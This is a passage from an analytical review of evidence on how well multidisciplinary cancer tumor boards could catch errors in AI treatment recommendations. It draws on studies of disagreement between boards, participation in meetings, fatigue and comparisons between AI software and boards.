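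Russo and colleagues found that the comparison groups in the observational studies often included patients who had become too ill for treatment or had died. Counting each patient as untreated until the day treatment begins can remove part of this bias. Velthaus-Rusik, Weller and colleagues (2026) did this in *Time dependent outcomes modeling in a real-world analysis*, a study of a molecular board in Hamburg. They found a hazard ratio for death of 0.80 for the board's first-choice targeted drug, but warn that doctors may still have given it to patients with better prospects.

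Even the trials can't isolate the effect of the board's judgment, because patients in the board groups also got genetic testing and targeted drugs, and the drugs could account for the whole benefit. Survival is also an insensitive measure of how well boards catch errors. Suppose a board corrects a serious error for 5% of patients, and each correction lowers the patient's risk of dying within five years from 60% to 40%. Overall mortality would fall by only one percentage point. If about 40% of all patients die in that time, a trial would need roughly 38,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably.

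The claim that boards prevent errors nonetheless appears in professional advice. In *Multidisciplinary meeting for breast cancer care*, Curigliano, Marotti and colleagues first mention a lower risk of medical error as a hypothesis that might explain better survival. Later, they state that board meetings are associated with fewer medical errors, without citing a count of errors, and use this to argue for more funding.

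### Whether the decision reaches the patient

A caught error helps only if the patient's treatment changes. In the Australian audit, doctors carried out the board's decision fully for 79.4% of patients, partly for 12.8% and not at all for 7.8%. *Adherence to interdisciplinary tumor board recommendations* (Braulke, Kober and colleagues, 2023) found that treatment followed the decision in 91.9% of 949 cases at two German centers. The study compared only the type of treatment, such as surgery or radiotherapy, so a different drug or dose still counted as following the decision. The Karachi hospital reported 100%, while a Ugandan study that Qureshi and colleagues cite found 57%.

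The usual reasons for departing from a board's decision are the patient's health and wishes. In the German study, medical reasons accounted for 45.4% of departures and the patient's wishes for 35.1%. In Bonn, 26% of departures happened because the patient died before treatment began.

These rates combine decisions that confirmed the doctor's plan with decisions that changed it. The rate for changed plans is the one that matters for caught errors, and it could well be lower, because doctors have little reason to resist a board that agrees with them.

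A correction can also come too late. In Miami, doctors carried out 71 of the radiologists' 97 recommendations, although the board agreed with only about 35, so at least 36 went ahead where the board advised something else. Jubane and colleagues suspect that many doctors acted before the board met, which was sometimes weeks after the scan. The same could happen if an AI's advice reaches the doctor before a panel reviews it.

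### How an AI's plan differs from a colleague's

When a surgeon proposes an operation, the other board members can ask why, and the surgeon may mention something from the examination that isn't in the file. A language model can also answer follow-up questions, but it can draw only on the file. Board members also know their colleagues' habits. Munro and colleagues describe a Scottish team that had worked together for more than eight years, long enough to learn who is too keen to operate. Members have less chance to learn the weaknesses of software, especially if an update changes those weaknesses.

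Doctors often bring a case because they want help. In Riyadh, they presented 79% of cases mainly to discuss the overall plan. When a board changes a tentative plan, it may be answering the doctor's question more than catching a mistake. An AI recommendation can look finished, and a busy board may treat it that way. Curigliano and colleagues advise that simple breast cancer cases usually need only approval of the recommendation, which would give the board little chance to notice that the AI had wrongly made a case look simple.

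On the other hand, overruling software embarrasses nobody, and a junior member may find it easier to contradict software than to contradict a senior surgeon. Only studies in which boards saw an AI's advice can show which of these differences matters more.

Some of the board's strengths should carry over to reviewing AI recommendations. A radiologist who re-reads the scans can correct a staging mistake whether a surgeon or an AI made it, and in Karachi the stage on the scans was the most common reason for replacing a plan. But no specialist on a board has the job of checking whether software has overlooked an earlier course of radiotherapy recorded deep in the patient's file.

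## What happens when different boards review the same cases

Researchers who audit a single board can't tell whether its decisions reflect its own judgment or the mix of patients it sees. They can avoid this problem by sending the same files to several boards, because any difference in the answers then comes from the boards. No board in these studies saw AI advice, but a board is likely to judge a proposed treatment partly by what its own members would have chosen. If boards choose differently, the same AI recommendation can be approved at one hospital and rejected at another.

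### Eleven Dutch boards and ten patients

In *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations* (2020), Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues had 11 Dutch lung cancer boards review the same ten patients. All ten had already had surgery for stage IIIA non-small cell lung cancer. Non-small cell is the most common type of lung cancer, and at stage IIIA it has spread within the chest but surgeons can sometimes still remove it. The researchers chose patients whose stage and treatment were open to argument.

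Each board received the same history, test reports and scans from before the treatment. A lung specialist presented the patients one or two at a time in the board's weekly meeting, as referrals for a second opinion, to keep the discussion as normal as possible. For two patients, the treating hospital couldn't repeat the review, so the researchers used its original decision.

The boards first had to stage the cancer by T, the tumor's size and local growth; N, its spread to lymph nodes; and M, its spread to distant parts of the body. Agreement was 91.8% on M but only 67.8% on T and 67.3% on N. Boards differed most on T when the tumor might have grown into a neighboring structure, such as the sac around the heart. Disagreements on N were usually about whether the cancer had reached the nodes in the middle of the chest (N2) or only those closer to the lung (N1).

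The researchers sorted the treatment plans into four categories: surgery, induction therapy (chemotherapy, radiation or both before possible surgery), chemoradiotherapy without surgery, and anything else. Agreement on treatment was 57.3%. The last column of the table shows how many boards assigned the same overall stage that the operation later revealed.

| Patient | Surgery | Induction therapy | Chemoradiotherapy | Other | Stage matched surgical findings |
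|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The 57.3% is the share of pairs of boards that agreed, averaged over the ten patients. Eleven boards make 55 pairs. For patient 6, the seven boards that chose induction therapy make 21 agreeing pairs and the three that chose surgery make 3 more, so 24 of the 55 pairs agreed (44%).

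To turn that into a kappa, Hoeijmakers and colleagues used a version that assumes boards choosing at random would pick each of the four categories equally often. Chance agreement is then 25%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.573 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.43$$

The result depends heavily on that assumption. The boards chose surgery in 68 of the 110 reviews. If we estimate chance agreement from how often they picked each treatment, it rises to 45% and kappa falls to 0.22.

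Patient 6 shows how a difference in staging can lead to different treatment. He was a 77-year-old man with a tumor in the upper left lung. A scan showed activity in the lymph nodes in the middle of his chest, which could have been cancer or inflammation, and a needle sample from one group of nodes had found no cancer. Five boards recorded N0, meaning no spread to the nodes, and six recorded N2. A patient whose nodes are thought to be clear can go straight to surgery, but suspected N2 disease is a reason to give chemotherapy or radiation first, which is called induction therapy. Three boards chose surgery. Of the seven that chose induction therapy, three wanted chemotherapy, three chemotherapy with radiation, and one radiation alone.

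Differences in staging could explain these totals, but the paper doesn't show which treatment each board chose for the stage it assigned this patient. Across all ten patients, Hoeijmakers and colleagues concluded that treatment varied mostly independently of stage, and boards that read the scans the same way still made different plans.

### France, Denmark and the German-speaking sarcoma boards

A larger group of French boards disagreed in much the same way. In *A prospective analysis of the management practices for patients* (2024), Jacob, Fournel and colleagues sent six cases of stage III lung cancer with N2 disease to 27 boards. The boards weren't unanimous on any of them. In three cases, a clear majority (78% to 88%) preferred drugs and radiation to surgery. In the other three, the boards split almost evenly. In the case that leaned most toward surgery, 56% chose surgery and 44% chose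 drugs and radiation. The type of hospital, the specialists present and the number of patients the hospital treated did not significantly predict a board's choice.

Boards disagree about esophageal cancer as well as lung cancer. Achiam, Nordsmark and colleagues gave 20 patients' files to the four Danish boards that handle esophageal cancer (*Clinically decisive (dis)agreement in multidisciplinary team assessment of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*). The boards agreed fairly well on whether surgeons could remove the tumor, but much less on whether the patient could withstand the operation. The researchers judged that the disagreement would have affected the care of 12 of the 20 patients.

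The lowest figures come from sarcoma, a rare cancer of soft tissue and bone. In *The sarcoma ring trial* (Roohani, Handtke and colleagues, 2025), 21 specialist boards, 20 in Germany and one in Austria, reviewed the same five cases of soft tissue sarcoma that had not spread. The median share of boards that chose the most popular plan for a case was 33.3%, and in one case it was only 14.3%. The researchers told the boards to assume that every patient was fit and wanted the fullest treatment, so differing guesses about fitness or wishes should explain little of the disagreement.

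The figure is low partly because plans with the same treatments in a different order counted as different. When the researchers counted treatment before surgery and treatment after it as the same, and ignored whether a board had added heat treatment, the median rose to 47.6%. The Dutch study used only four broad categories, and by the same measure its median would be 77%.

The sarcoma boards also rated how far their own members agreed on each plan, from 1 to 10, and the average was 9.5. Each board was almost unanimous about plans that most other boards hadn't chosen. We would expect this if the members of a board share training, habits and a case summary, and it means that unanimity within a board is weak evidence that its decision is right. A board that unanimously rejects an AI's plan may simply have a strong local preference.

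### Showing one board the same case twice

Some of the disagreement between boards may come from inconsistency within each board. If one board would give different answers to the same case on different days, two boards with the same skills and preferences will often disagree.

*Surgical or medical strategy* (Mainguene, Basse and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a mock board would repeat a French board's decisions on past lung cancer cases. The study randomly drew 30 of 97 patients: ten whom the board had sent for surgery, ten whom it had sent for drugs and radiation, and ten whose plan had changed from surgery to drugs and radiation after their initial treatment. The mock board discussed the cases without knowing the original decisions and reached the same decision in 70% of them, with a kappa of 0.43. Agreement was higher when the cancer had reached few lymph nodes in the middle of the chest.

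The kappa equals the Dutch one, but the two aren't comparable because the patients, the treatment options and possibly the method of calculation differ. The switched patients made up a third of the sample but only 13 of the original 97 patients, which probably made the test harder than normal practice. Even so, the 70% figure suggests that always using the same board wouldn't remove the variation. The board of the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bengaluru, India, also re-reviewed some of its old cases for a comparison with an AI system.

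If boards are this inconsistent, some apparent catches will be luck. A board that rejects an AI's recommendation for surgery in a borderline case might have recommended surgery itself on another day. To tell reliable catches from lucky ones, researchers would have to show a board the same wrong recommendation more than once, far enough apart for members to forget it.

### Fifty mock cases for Japan's molecular boards

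In Japan, public insurance covers broad genetic testing of tumors only if a molecular tumor board reviews the results. To test whether different boards would give patients the same advice, researchers there wrote 50 mock cases, and leading physicians from the hospitals involved agreed on an ideal recommendation for each. The boards of 12 leading hospitals then reviewed the cases without seeing those recommendations.

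*A prospective study comparing highly qualified Molecular Tumor Boards with AI-powered software* (Bando, Naito and colleagues, 2024) reports that the boards matched the consensus 62% of the time on average, with individual hospitals ranging from 48% to 86%. Agreement was 88% to 100%, depending on the grade of evidence, when the link between a mutation and a drug was well established, but only 18% to 30% when the treatment was still under investigation. The same board sometimes made different recommendations for similar test results, an inconsistency that Mainguene and colleagues also found in lung cancer.

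Other comparisons of molecular boards fit this pattern. In *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data*, two boards interpreted the same tumor profiles, and their treatment options overlapped by 66% on average. They agreed more when the evidence came from patients rather than laboratory work. The eight Dutch molecular boards, which share data and follow a common national procedure, reached high agreement even on rare mutations, so low agreement isn't inevitable. *A Learning Program for Treatment Recommendations by Molecular Tumor Boards* describes how Japanese researchers have since tried to raise agreement through training.

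An AI system called QA Commons also made recommendations for the 50 Japanese cases. It matches a patient's mutations and history to a database of drugs, approvals and clinical trials. Its recommendations agreed with the consensus in 84% of cases, well above the average board and about the same as the best one. Some of the paper's authors work for the company that develops QA Commons.

For the cases with strong evidence, the software's 84% against the boards' 62% plausibly means that the software chooses better treatments than the boards do. For the rest, it mainly means that the software's choices resemble one committee's. In a test planned for 100 real cases, the company will load the committee's regularly updated list of recommended treatments into the software beforehand, so the result will partly measure whether the software can look up the committee's answers.

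### The board as a source of chance

Suppose each board accepts only AI recommendations that match its own plan. For the Dutch patient 6, seven boards would accept induction therapy and four would reject it, while three would accept surgery and eight would reject it. If either recommendation is wrong, whether a board rejects it depends on which hospital the patient attends.

The disagreement also limits how well any AI can score. An AI that gives one recommendation per patient would agree most with the Dutch boards if it always picked the most popular treatment for each case. It would then match them in 80 of the 110 reviews, or 73%. Even an AI that was always right could not score higher on these cases. A concordance of 73% with a board can therefore be a poor result on routine cases and the best possible result on hard ones. Readers cannot tell which it is unless the study also reports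 how often boards agree with each other.

The Japanese figures give a rough idea of how an average board would perform with good software if it rejected every recommendation that differed from its own choice. If we count the consensus as right, the software is right in 84% of cases and the board in 62%, so the software is right and the board wrong in 22% to 38% of all cases. The board would therefore reject between 26% and 45% of the software's correct recommendations. It could catch anywhere from none to all of the software's errors, because we can't tell from the published averages whether the board and the software fail on the same cases.

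Real boards are more flexible than this calculation assumes. Members may well accept a reasonable plan that they hadn't thought of, which would lower the false rejection rate, but the same openness would let some wrong plans through. The calculation still illustrates why a hospital can't rely on a catch rate measured elsewhere. A study that plants errors in one board's cases measures only that board's catch rate, and a board with different habits could do much better or worse with the same errors.

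### How much of the disagreement is error

The disagreement between boards may partly reflect the choice of cases. The researchers mostly chose hard ones, and competent boards can differ when the evidence is thin. In *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC*, Cortinovis, Canova and colleagues (2026) argue that variation between boards may point to gaps in the evidence as well as a lack of standardization. They cite an international survey in which specialists largely agreed about tumors that surgeons clearly could or could not remove, but agreed less about those in between.

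The point about hard cases is largely right, and the Dutch and French figures should not be applied to routine patients. Gouliaev, Szejniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced*, report that four Danish boards disagreed about the stage or the aim of treatment in 16 of 60 fictitious lung cancer cases, which ranged from early to advanced disease. The boards agreed in nearly three quarters of the cases, although only on these broad questions, and four boards have fewer chances to disagree than 11 or 27.

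Limited evidence accounts for much of the remaining disagreement about treatment. Guidelines for stage III lung cancer allow both chemoradiotherapy alone and combinations that include surgery, so a board that picks either one isn't making a mistake. Recommendations also depend on what a board's hospital can provide. When boards discussed the Danish cases, some centers offered immunotherapy before surgery and others didn't yet. In *The initial assessment of expert panel performance in core hospitals*, an earlier Japanese comparison with two mock cases, boards at hospitals more active in drug trials seemed to recommend more of them.

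Mainguene and colleagues add that patients whose two reviews conflicted didn't seem to survive any longer or shorter than the others. That would suggest both choices were reasonable, but only about nine of the 30 patients had conflicting reviews, far too few to detect even a large difference.

The reply doesn't cover disagreements about facts, such as whether the cancer has reached a lymph node. For patient 6, five boards recorded N0 and six recorded N2, but surgeons found N1 disease, so all 11 were wrong. Across the ten patients, the boards' overall stage matched the surgical findings in 56 of 110 reviews, or 51%. That isn't evidence of carelessness, because Hoeijmakers and colleagues cite rates of 50% to 60% for lung cancer in general, and scans can't show everything that an operation can. But an AI recommendation based on the wrong stage is wrong regardless of local preference, and about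 half of these reviews also started from the wrong stage.

Other differences arose because some boards departed from the Dutch guideline. Hoeijmakers and colleagues worked out the next step it called for with each patient, and the boards proposed that step in 79 of 110 reviews (72%). For example, the guideline calls for an MRI scan of the brain before doctors try to cure cancer at this stage. Seven of the ten patients hadn't had one, and fewer than half of the boards asked for it. Some of the 31 departures are excusable, because the guideline leaves room for judgment about when to sample the lymph nodes surgically, and a board might have ordered a missing scan later. The researchers thought boards may have denied three patients the best treatment. One of those boards proposed antibiotics and a steroid, with another look after a month.

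The Japanese boards provide the cleanest test because the researchers graded the evidence separately. In cases with strong evidence, the boards matched the consensus 89% of the time on average, but hospitals ranged from 78% to 100%, a gap that weak evidence can't explain. Boards should be best at catching an AI's errors in these cases, and the gap suggests that some would miss errors that others would catch. The true gap could be smaller, since the cases were mock ones and some members may have made less effort than they would for a patient.

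In October 2024, 52 Danish specialists met in five regional groups to find out how much disagreement would disappear if everyone discussed the cases together. They reviewed 15 of the cases on which the boards had disagreed most, and one radiologist and one nuclear medicine specialist presented the scans to everybody. The groups agreed on the stage in 10 cases, up from 3, and on the treatment in 5, up from none. In three cases they still couldn't agree on whether to aim for a cure, because the file didn't record how well the patient could manage daily life, which some groups considered essential.

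The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The organizers had picked the cases with the most disagreement, and if part of that disagreement was chance, a second round would show more agreement whatever the format. The participants also knew they were meant to reach consensus. Still, reading the scans together plausibly helped with staging, and the three unresolved cases could be resolved by adding a line of missing information. Gouliaev and colleagues recommend a national board for selected difficult cases.

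So where strong evidence established the right answer, perhaps a tenth of the boards' answers were wrong, with large differences between hospitals. Where the evidence was weak, most of the variation can't be counted as error, so those cases shouldn't be used to test how well boards catch errors.

Agreement between boards doesn't guarantee that they are right either. All 11 Dutch boards staged patient 8's lymph nodes as N1 and the cancer overall as IIIA. Surgery revealed N2 disease, which made the cancer stage IIIB. If an AI had staged the patient the same way the boards did, no board in the study would have contradicted it.

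## Who speaks, and what gets discussed, in board meetings

A board can correct an AI's advice only if a member knows that it is wrong and says so. Researchers have observed or filmed board meetings to record which facts members present, who talks and how long each case takes. These boards were not reviewing AI advice, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about how boards catch AI errors.

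### How observers score a meeting

Many of these researchers use the Metric for the Observation of Decision-making, known as MDT-MODe. A trained observer sits in the meeting and scores each case as the board discusses it. The version that Soukup and colleagues used with four London boards has 13 items, each scored from 1 to 5. Six items rate the information presented:

- the patient's history
- radiology results
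- pathology results
- other illnesses and general fitness
- psychological and social circumstances
- the patient's own views on treatment

The other seven rate the contributions of the chair, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists, nurses and coordinator. The observer also notes whether the board reached a clear decision.

Observers use written descriptions of what each score means. Hahlweg, Didi and colleagues (2017), in *Process quality of decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer team meetings*, adapted the instrument for boards in Hamburg. In their version, radiology gets a 5 if members look at the images and discuss them, a 3 if someone relays the written report, and a 1 if the board gets no radiology. The patient's views get a 5 only if someone who has met the patient presents them in detail.

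To check reliability, pairs of surgeons in the London study independently scored 273 of the 1,045 cases. Researchers measure agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two observers' scores match completely, and usually want at least 0.70. The median correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 across the four boards, but some individual items fell as low as 0.27. In Hamburg, the two observers' radiology scores didn't agree at all until they revised the scale and practiced with it. A board's average scores are therefore more trustworthy than the score on one item for one patient.

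Observers using the instrument don't judge whether the information or the decision is correct, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in errors. A board that studied the scans, heard from every specialist and then accepted a wrong recommendation would score very well.

### What boards hear about the patient

In *Analysing Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Patient Management* (2018), Gandamihardja, Soukup and colleagues scored 346 case reviews by a breast cancer board at a London teaching hospital. Hahlweg and colleagues scored 249 cases in 29 sessions across 11 kinds of cancer board. The table gives the average information scores.

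| Information presented | London breast board | Hamburg boards |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Radiology | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Pathology | 4.4 | not rated |
| Other illnesses and fitness | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Psychological and social circumstances | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Patient's views | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Both studies found that boards hear a lot about the tumor but little about the patient. In 86% of the Hamburg cases, nobody presented the patient's views. Gandamihardja and colleagues point out that most breast cancer patients are otherwise well at diagnosis, which may explain some of the low score for other illnesses in London. That explanation fits the Hamburg boards less well, since they covered many cancers, including liver and lung cancer.

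Even a high score for history doesn't necessarily mean that the presenter mentioned earlier cancer treatment. The Hamburg scale describes a complete history as the patient's name, age, main health problem, family diseases and medications, so a presenter could apparently earn a 5 without mentioning the previous radiotherapy that the software in Mainz missed.

Sometimes nobody at the meeting could have supplied missing facts about the patient from memory. In 72 of the 346 London reviews (21%), no team member had seen the patient before the meeting. *Patients’ Non-Medical Characteristics Contribute to Collective Medical Decision-Making*, a French study of 290 cases, found that the physician in charge of the patient was absent for 39% of them.

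Missing information stops a board from deciding only if the board treats it as essential. Hahlweg and colleagues found that the Hamburg boards made no recommendation in 25% of cases. Each extra point in the score for the patient's history lowered the odds of making no recommendation by about 70%, and each extra point for radiology lowered them by about 32%. Scores for other illnesses and for the patient's views made no clear difference. The London breast board reached a recommendation in 92% of reviews, although it heard almost nothing about most patients' other illnesses.

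Soukup and colleagues' study of four London boards doesn't quite fit this pattern. It used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, and found four groups: radiology, pathology, the management of the meeting, and a mixed group that included the patient's circumstances and the contributions of surgeons, oncologists and nurses. Higher scores in each group predicted that the board would reach a decision. But because the mixed group combines the patient's circumstances with the specialists' contributions, we can't tell whether the circumstances predicted a decision on their own.

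Reaching a decision is also a poor measure of success. A board that postpones a case because a scan is missing may be preventing an error, and a board that approved every AI recommendation would reach a decision every time. The Hamburg result is still worrying for the review of AI advice. If an AI recommends intensive chemotherapy for a patient too frail for it, the board probably won't postpone the case just because nobody has mentioned the patient's fitness.

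### Who does the talking

Direct measurements of dominance come from three British boards that researchers filmed in 2015 and 2016. *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* (Soukup, Lamb and colleagues, 2023) uses a detailed transcript of 24 cases, eight from each board, to show how much each discipline contributed.

| Discipline | Breast | Colorectal | Gynecologic |
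|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 39% | 63% | 40% |
| Oncologists | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Radiologists | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| Pathologists | 13% | 5% | 21% |
| Specialist nurses | 4% | 15% | 10% |
| Coordinators | 0.3% | 1% | 1% |

The paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of speaking time, but they appear to be counts of how often members opened an exchange or responded to one. If so, a one-word answer would count as much as a long explanation. The abstract's 4% figure for nurses also comes from the breast board alone.

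Surgeons spoke most on all three boards, partly because there were more of them. The breast board usually had four surgeons and two oncologists, so the average oncologist there contributed more than the average surgeon. On the colorectal board, the oncologist and the pathologist joined by video with frequent sound problems, which may be why they said so little. The analysis covered only 24 of the 822 cases the researchers filmed, and those 24 were chosen partly for clear audio.

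Soukup, Murtagh and colleagues (2021), in *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer*, counted which disciplines took part at all in the same 24 cases. Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and nurses all spoke in only two cases. In 13 cases, only two or three of the five disciplines spoke. Nurses took part in 11 discussions and oncologists in 10. A surgeon, an oncologist or both announced the decision in 22 cases, and nobody stated one aloud in the other two.

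Many members of other countries' boards also say nothing. In Hamburg, an average of 18 professionals attended a session, but only four or five spoke about any one case. In the French study, 43% of the 210 discussions with participant counts involved two or fewer practitioners. So the number of reviewers in the earlier calculations of how often a panel misses an error should often be closer to three or four than to the number of people in the room. Silent members may also be checking the case, and Gandamihardja and colleagues warn that silence is hard to interpret, but the board still misses an error if the members who notice it don't speak up.

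In one filmed case, a nurse's question reopened a nearly settled decision on the breast board, the board where nurses spoke least. The pathologist and radiologist had reported that a woman had a benign abscess, and the surgeons were ready to reassure and discharge her. The nurse asked whether anyone wanted to see the abscess, and after three more minutes of discussion, the board decided on a clinical review instead. The paper doesn't report what the review found, so we don't know whether the nurse had caught an error.

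Horlait, Baes and colleagues (2019), in *How multidisciplinary are multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer care*, observed 59 meetings at five Belgian hospitals. In the formal tumor boards, nurses, psychologists and other non-medical staff said little or nothing. In less formal ward meetings, the same professions spoke freely about patients' families, wishes and state of mind, and teams sometimes changed a plan that the board had approved. The researchers don't report how many plans changed or show that the changes were improvements, but the changes suggest that boards were approving plans without facts that their colleagues considered decisive.

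These measurements compare disciplines and reveal less about rank. The members in the British transcripts were all senior. At the Belgian academic hospitals, trainees presented medical information but had no prominent role in the decisions. The chair's effect is also uncertain. On the four London boards, a surgeon's chairing and surgical input were weakly negatively correlated (−0.19). Observers in Hamburg gave the chair the lowest possible score in 58% of cases, which could mean that the chair interrupted people, took part reluctantly or couldn't be identified. The same observers rated the teams' behavior 4.4 out of 5, so weak chairing didn't usually go with hostile or domineering discussion.

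### What members say about holding back

Observers can count who speaks in a meeting, but researchers have to ask members whether they chose to stay silent. The answers reflect how members experience the meeting, which may differ from what happens in it.

*Exploring non-physician care professionals' roles in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* (Horlait, De Regge and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 32 Belgian nurses, psychologists, social workers and data managers. Many described practical obstacles. Physicians sat in the middle and everyone else sat around the edge, where it was hard to follow the discussion. The pace left time only for medical facts, and one nurse thought the chair wouldn't tolerate anything else. A social worker who had spoken up only two or three times said, "I felt like a burglar."

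Others held back because they didn't think their information mattered. Most of the psychologists believed medical facts should decide the treatment. Experienced and specialist nurses were more confident and spoke up, partly because the physicians had come to trust their judgment of what was relevant. One nurse described cases where the physician had already given the patient a standard treatment plan, which made the board "purely an administrative matter."

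Doctors do not always register their disagreement either. In a survey at four Australian hospitals, 85% of doctors had at some time disagreed with a board's final decision in an important way, but 71% did not formally dissent when this happened. Some of them may have argued their case and lost, but the survey still suggests that doctors can have serious doubts about a decision recorded as unanimous.

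In *The cancer multi-disciplinary team from the co-ordinators' perspective*, a British survey of meeting coordinators, nearly half of the respondents said that disagreement did not happen very often. Two thirds reported that surgeons chaired their meetings. When the usual chair was away, 84% thought the meeting went the same, 13% thought it went worse and 3% better. This is some evidence against the idea that one domineering chair usually controls the outcome, although the replacement may often be another surgeon.

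None of these studies shows that dominance leads to worse decisions. The studies of the British and Hamburg boards didn't assess whether decisions were right, and the interviews and surveys couldn't. Soukup and colleagues' 2023 paper cites earlier work in which boards whose members responded more to one another had better decision-making, but one discipline can still dominate such a board. *Factors influencing the quality and functioning of oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* (Walraven, van der Hel and colleagues, 2022) notes that no evidence-based criteria guarantee a good meeting.

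Basta, Baur and colleagues (*Is there a Benefit of Multidisciplinary Cancer Team Meetings*, 2016) checked the diagnoses of Dutch gastrointestinal boards against pathology or follow-up. If observers also scored who spoke in such meetings, researchers could test whether boards with a dominant discipline make more mistakes.

### Minutes per case, and the end of a long meeting

The three filmed boards averaged between two and a half and three and a half minutes per patient. The Hamburg boards averaged 4.4 minutes and the French ones seven. Individual reviews varied widely, from 10 seconds to almost 13 minutes on one London breast board.

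*Do multidisciplinary cancer care teams suffer decision-making fatigue* (Soukup, Gandamihardja and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,335 reviews by that board between 2013 and 2015. The board's meetings lasted about three hours. Over the study, the average number of patients per meeting rose from 42 to 62, and the average time per patient fell from 3 minutes 20 seconds to 2 minutes 6 seconds. If an AI had been wrong about 10% of those 62 patients, the board would have had to find about six errors, with roughly two minutes for each recommendation.

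The researchers added up the six information scores for each case, for a total between 6 and 30, and did the same for six contribution scores. In the phase before the board introduced a 10-minute break halfway through its meetings, the information total fell from 16.4 in the first half to 15.1 in the second, and the contribution total fell from 22.7 to 21.5. In the next phase, with the break, the information total stayed at about 16 in both halves, and the contribution total rose from 17.7 to 19.9.

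This is reasonable evidence that discussion gets worse late in long meetings, but the decline was small, and fatigue may not be the only cause. If the board left simpler cases until the end, members would have had less to say about them. The break also didn't raise the overall standard, since members contributed less in both halves of meetings with a break than in the second half of meetings without one. Soukup and colleagues suggest that friction over who was chairing and the growing workload may explain this.

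The filmed boards showed a similar decline. Pauses, interruptions, unfinished sentences and other signs of strained or distracted speech were 45% more frequent in cases from the second half of meetings. Most of the increase came from the breast board, where these signs nearly doubled. They rose by 14% and 18% in the other two boards. Each board had only four cases from each half, so a few difficult cases could have produced the difference.

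The researchers in these studies did not check whether late decisions were worse. Soukup and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that mental fatigue leads people to rush decisions and stick with the status quo. For AI advice, the main worry is that a tired board may be more likely to let the AI's recommendation stand if it is the default.

### Who would notice an AI's error

Who needs to speak up depends on the type of AI error. Surgeons and oncologists are likely to notice when the AI contradicts a well-known guideline. They already do most of the talking and announce the decisions, so such an error should come up unless the leading surgeon prefers the wrong treatment.

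A board depends on its radiologist or pathologist to catch an error about a scan or a tissue sample. Both spoke fairly often on the filmed boards, but the radiologists mostly answered other people and rarely started an exchange. On the colorectal board, the pathologist only responded to others. If an AI has already summarized the scan in the case file and the summary looks complete, a specialist who waits for a question may never get one.

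Boards are most likely to miss errors about the patient's fitness, wishes or home life. These are everyday examples of the hidden profile, since the person who knows the decisive fact is often a nurse, and some boards don't have one. In *Multidisciplinary Decision-Making and Integrated Strategies in Stage III Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a survey of mostly Italian clinicians, only 23% of respondents reported that their team included a nurse.

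Suppose a nurse at the meeting knows that the AI is wrong about the patient. If she spoke only as often as nurses did on the filmed boards, the board would hear from her in 46% of cases. She would probably speak more often when she had something important to say, so 46% isn't an estimate of how often the board would catch the error. But she would still have to interrupt a fast discussion among people who expect to hear about the tumor, and then persuade them.

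### When deference makes sense

Unequal participation isn't necessarily a fault. If the only open question is what a tissue sample shows, the pathologist should answer it, and a social worker doesn't need to speak. On the gynecologic board, five of the eight transcribed cases involved only a surgeon and a pathologist, who may have been the only people needed. Soukup and colleagues (2021) recommend sending straightforward cases to a smaller meeting so that the full board can concentrate on complex ones.

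Deferring to an expert can also be more accurate than counting everyone's opinion equally. Suppose a radiologist reads one type of scan correctly 90% of the time, and four colleagues are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of all five is right only 79% of the time, so the board would be right more often if it followed the radiologist.

People who rarely speak may still have a decisive say in their own field. *A qualitative study of how clinicians reach agreement in perioperative pathway development* describes large hospital meetings, not tumor boards, in which surgeons and anesthetists took the lead. Nurses and allied health staff mostly spoke within their expertise or when prompted, but could in effect veto items in their own area. In *Interprofessional KOPAL case conferences on patients with non-oncological palliative care needs*, the pattern was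 almost the reverse of a tumor board's. Nurses usually ran the meetings, and they and the family doctors did most of the talking, while some palliative care physicians stayed in the background. Some observers thought this was because those physicians didn't know the patient personally.

These are good arguments for letting the person who knows most about a question answer it, but they don't justify letting surgeons make 63% of the contributions whatever the question is. Deference also works only if the board can tell whose knowledge it needs. That is harder with an AI's recommendation because nobody knows in advance whether it is wrong about the scan, the guideline or the patient. In the abscess case, the board had already heard from the radiologist and the pathologist, the obvious people to trust, but the surgeons looked again only after a nurse asked a question.

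## Studies comparing AI recommendations with board decisions

In most other studies that involve both an AI and a board, the two work separately. Researchers take cases that a board has decided, remove the board's conclusion from the file and ask the AI for a recommendation. They then sort both answers into categories and count how often the categories match.

This design is cheap, can cover hundreds of real patients, and can't harm them, because nobody acts on the AI's answer. It can also show which kinds of cases an AI and a board tend to disagree about. But board members in these studies don't accept or reject AI recommendations, so the results are only indirect evidence of how often boards catch AI errors.

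### Watson for Oncology

Most of the older comparisons used Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Hospitals began using it commercially in 2015. The Hospitalist reported from a breast cancer conference in 2016 that the system analyzed more than 100 facts about a patient and labeled treatments green (recommended), amber (for consideration) or red (not recommended).

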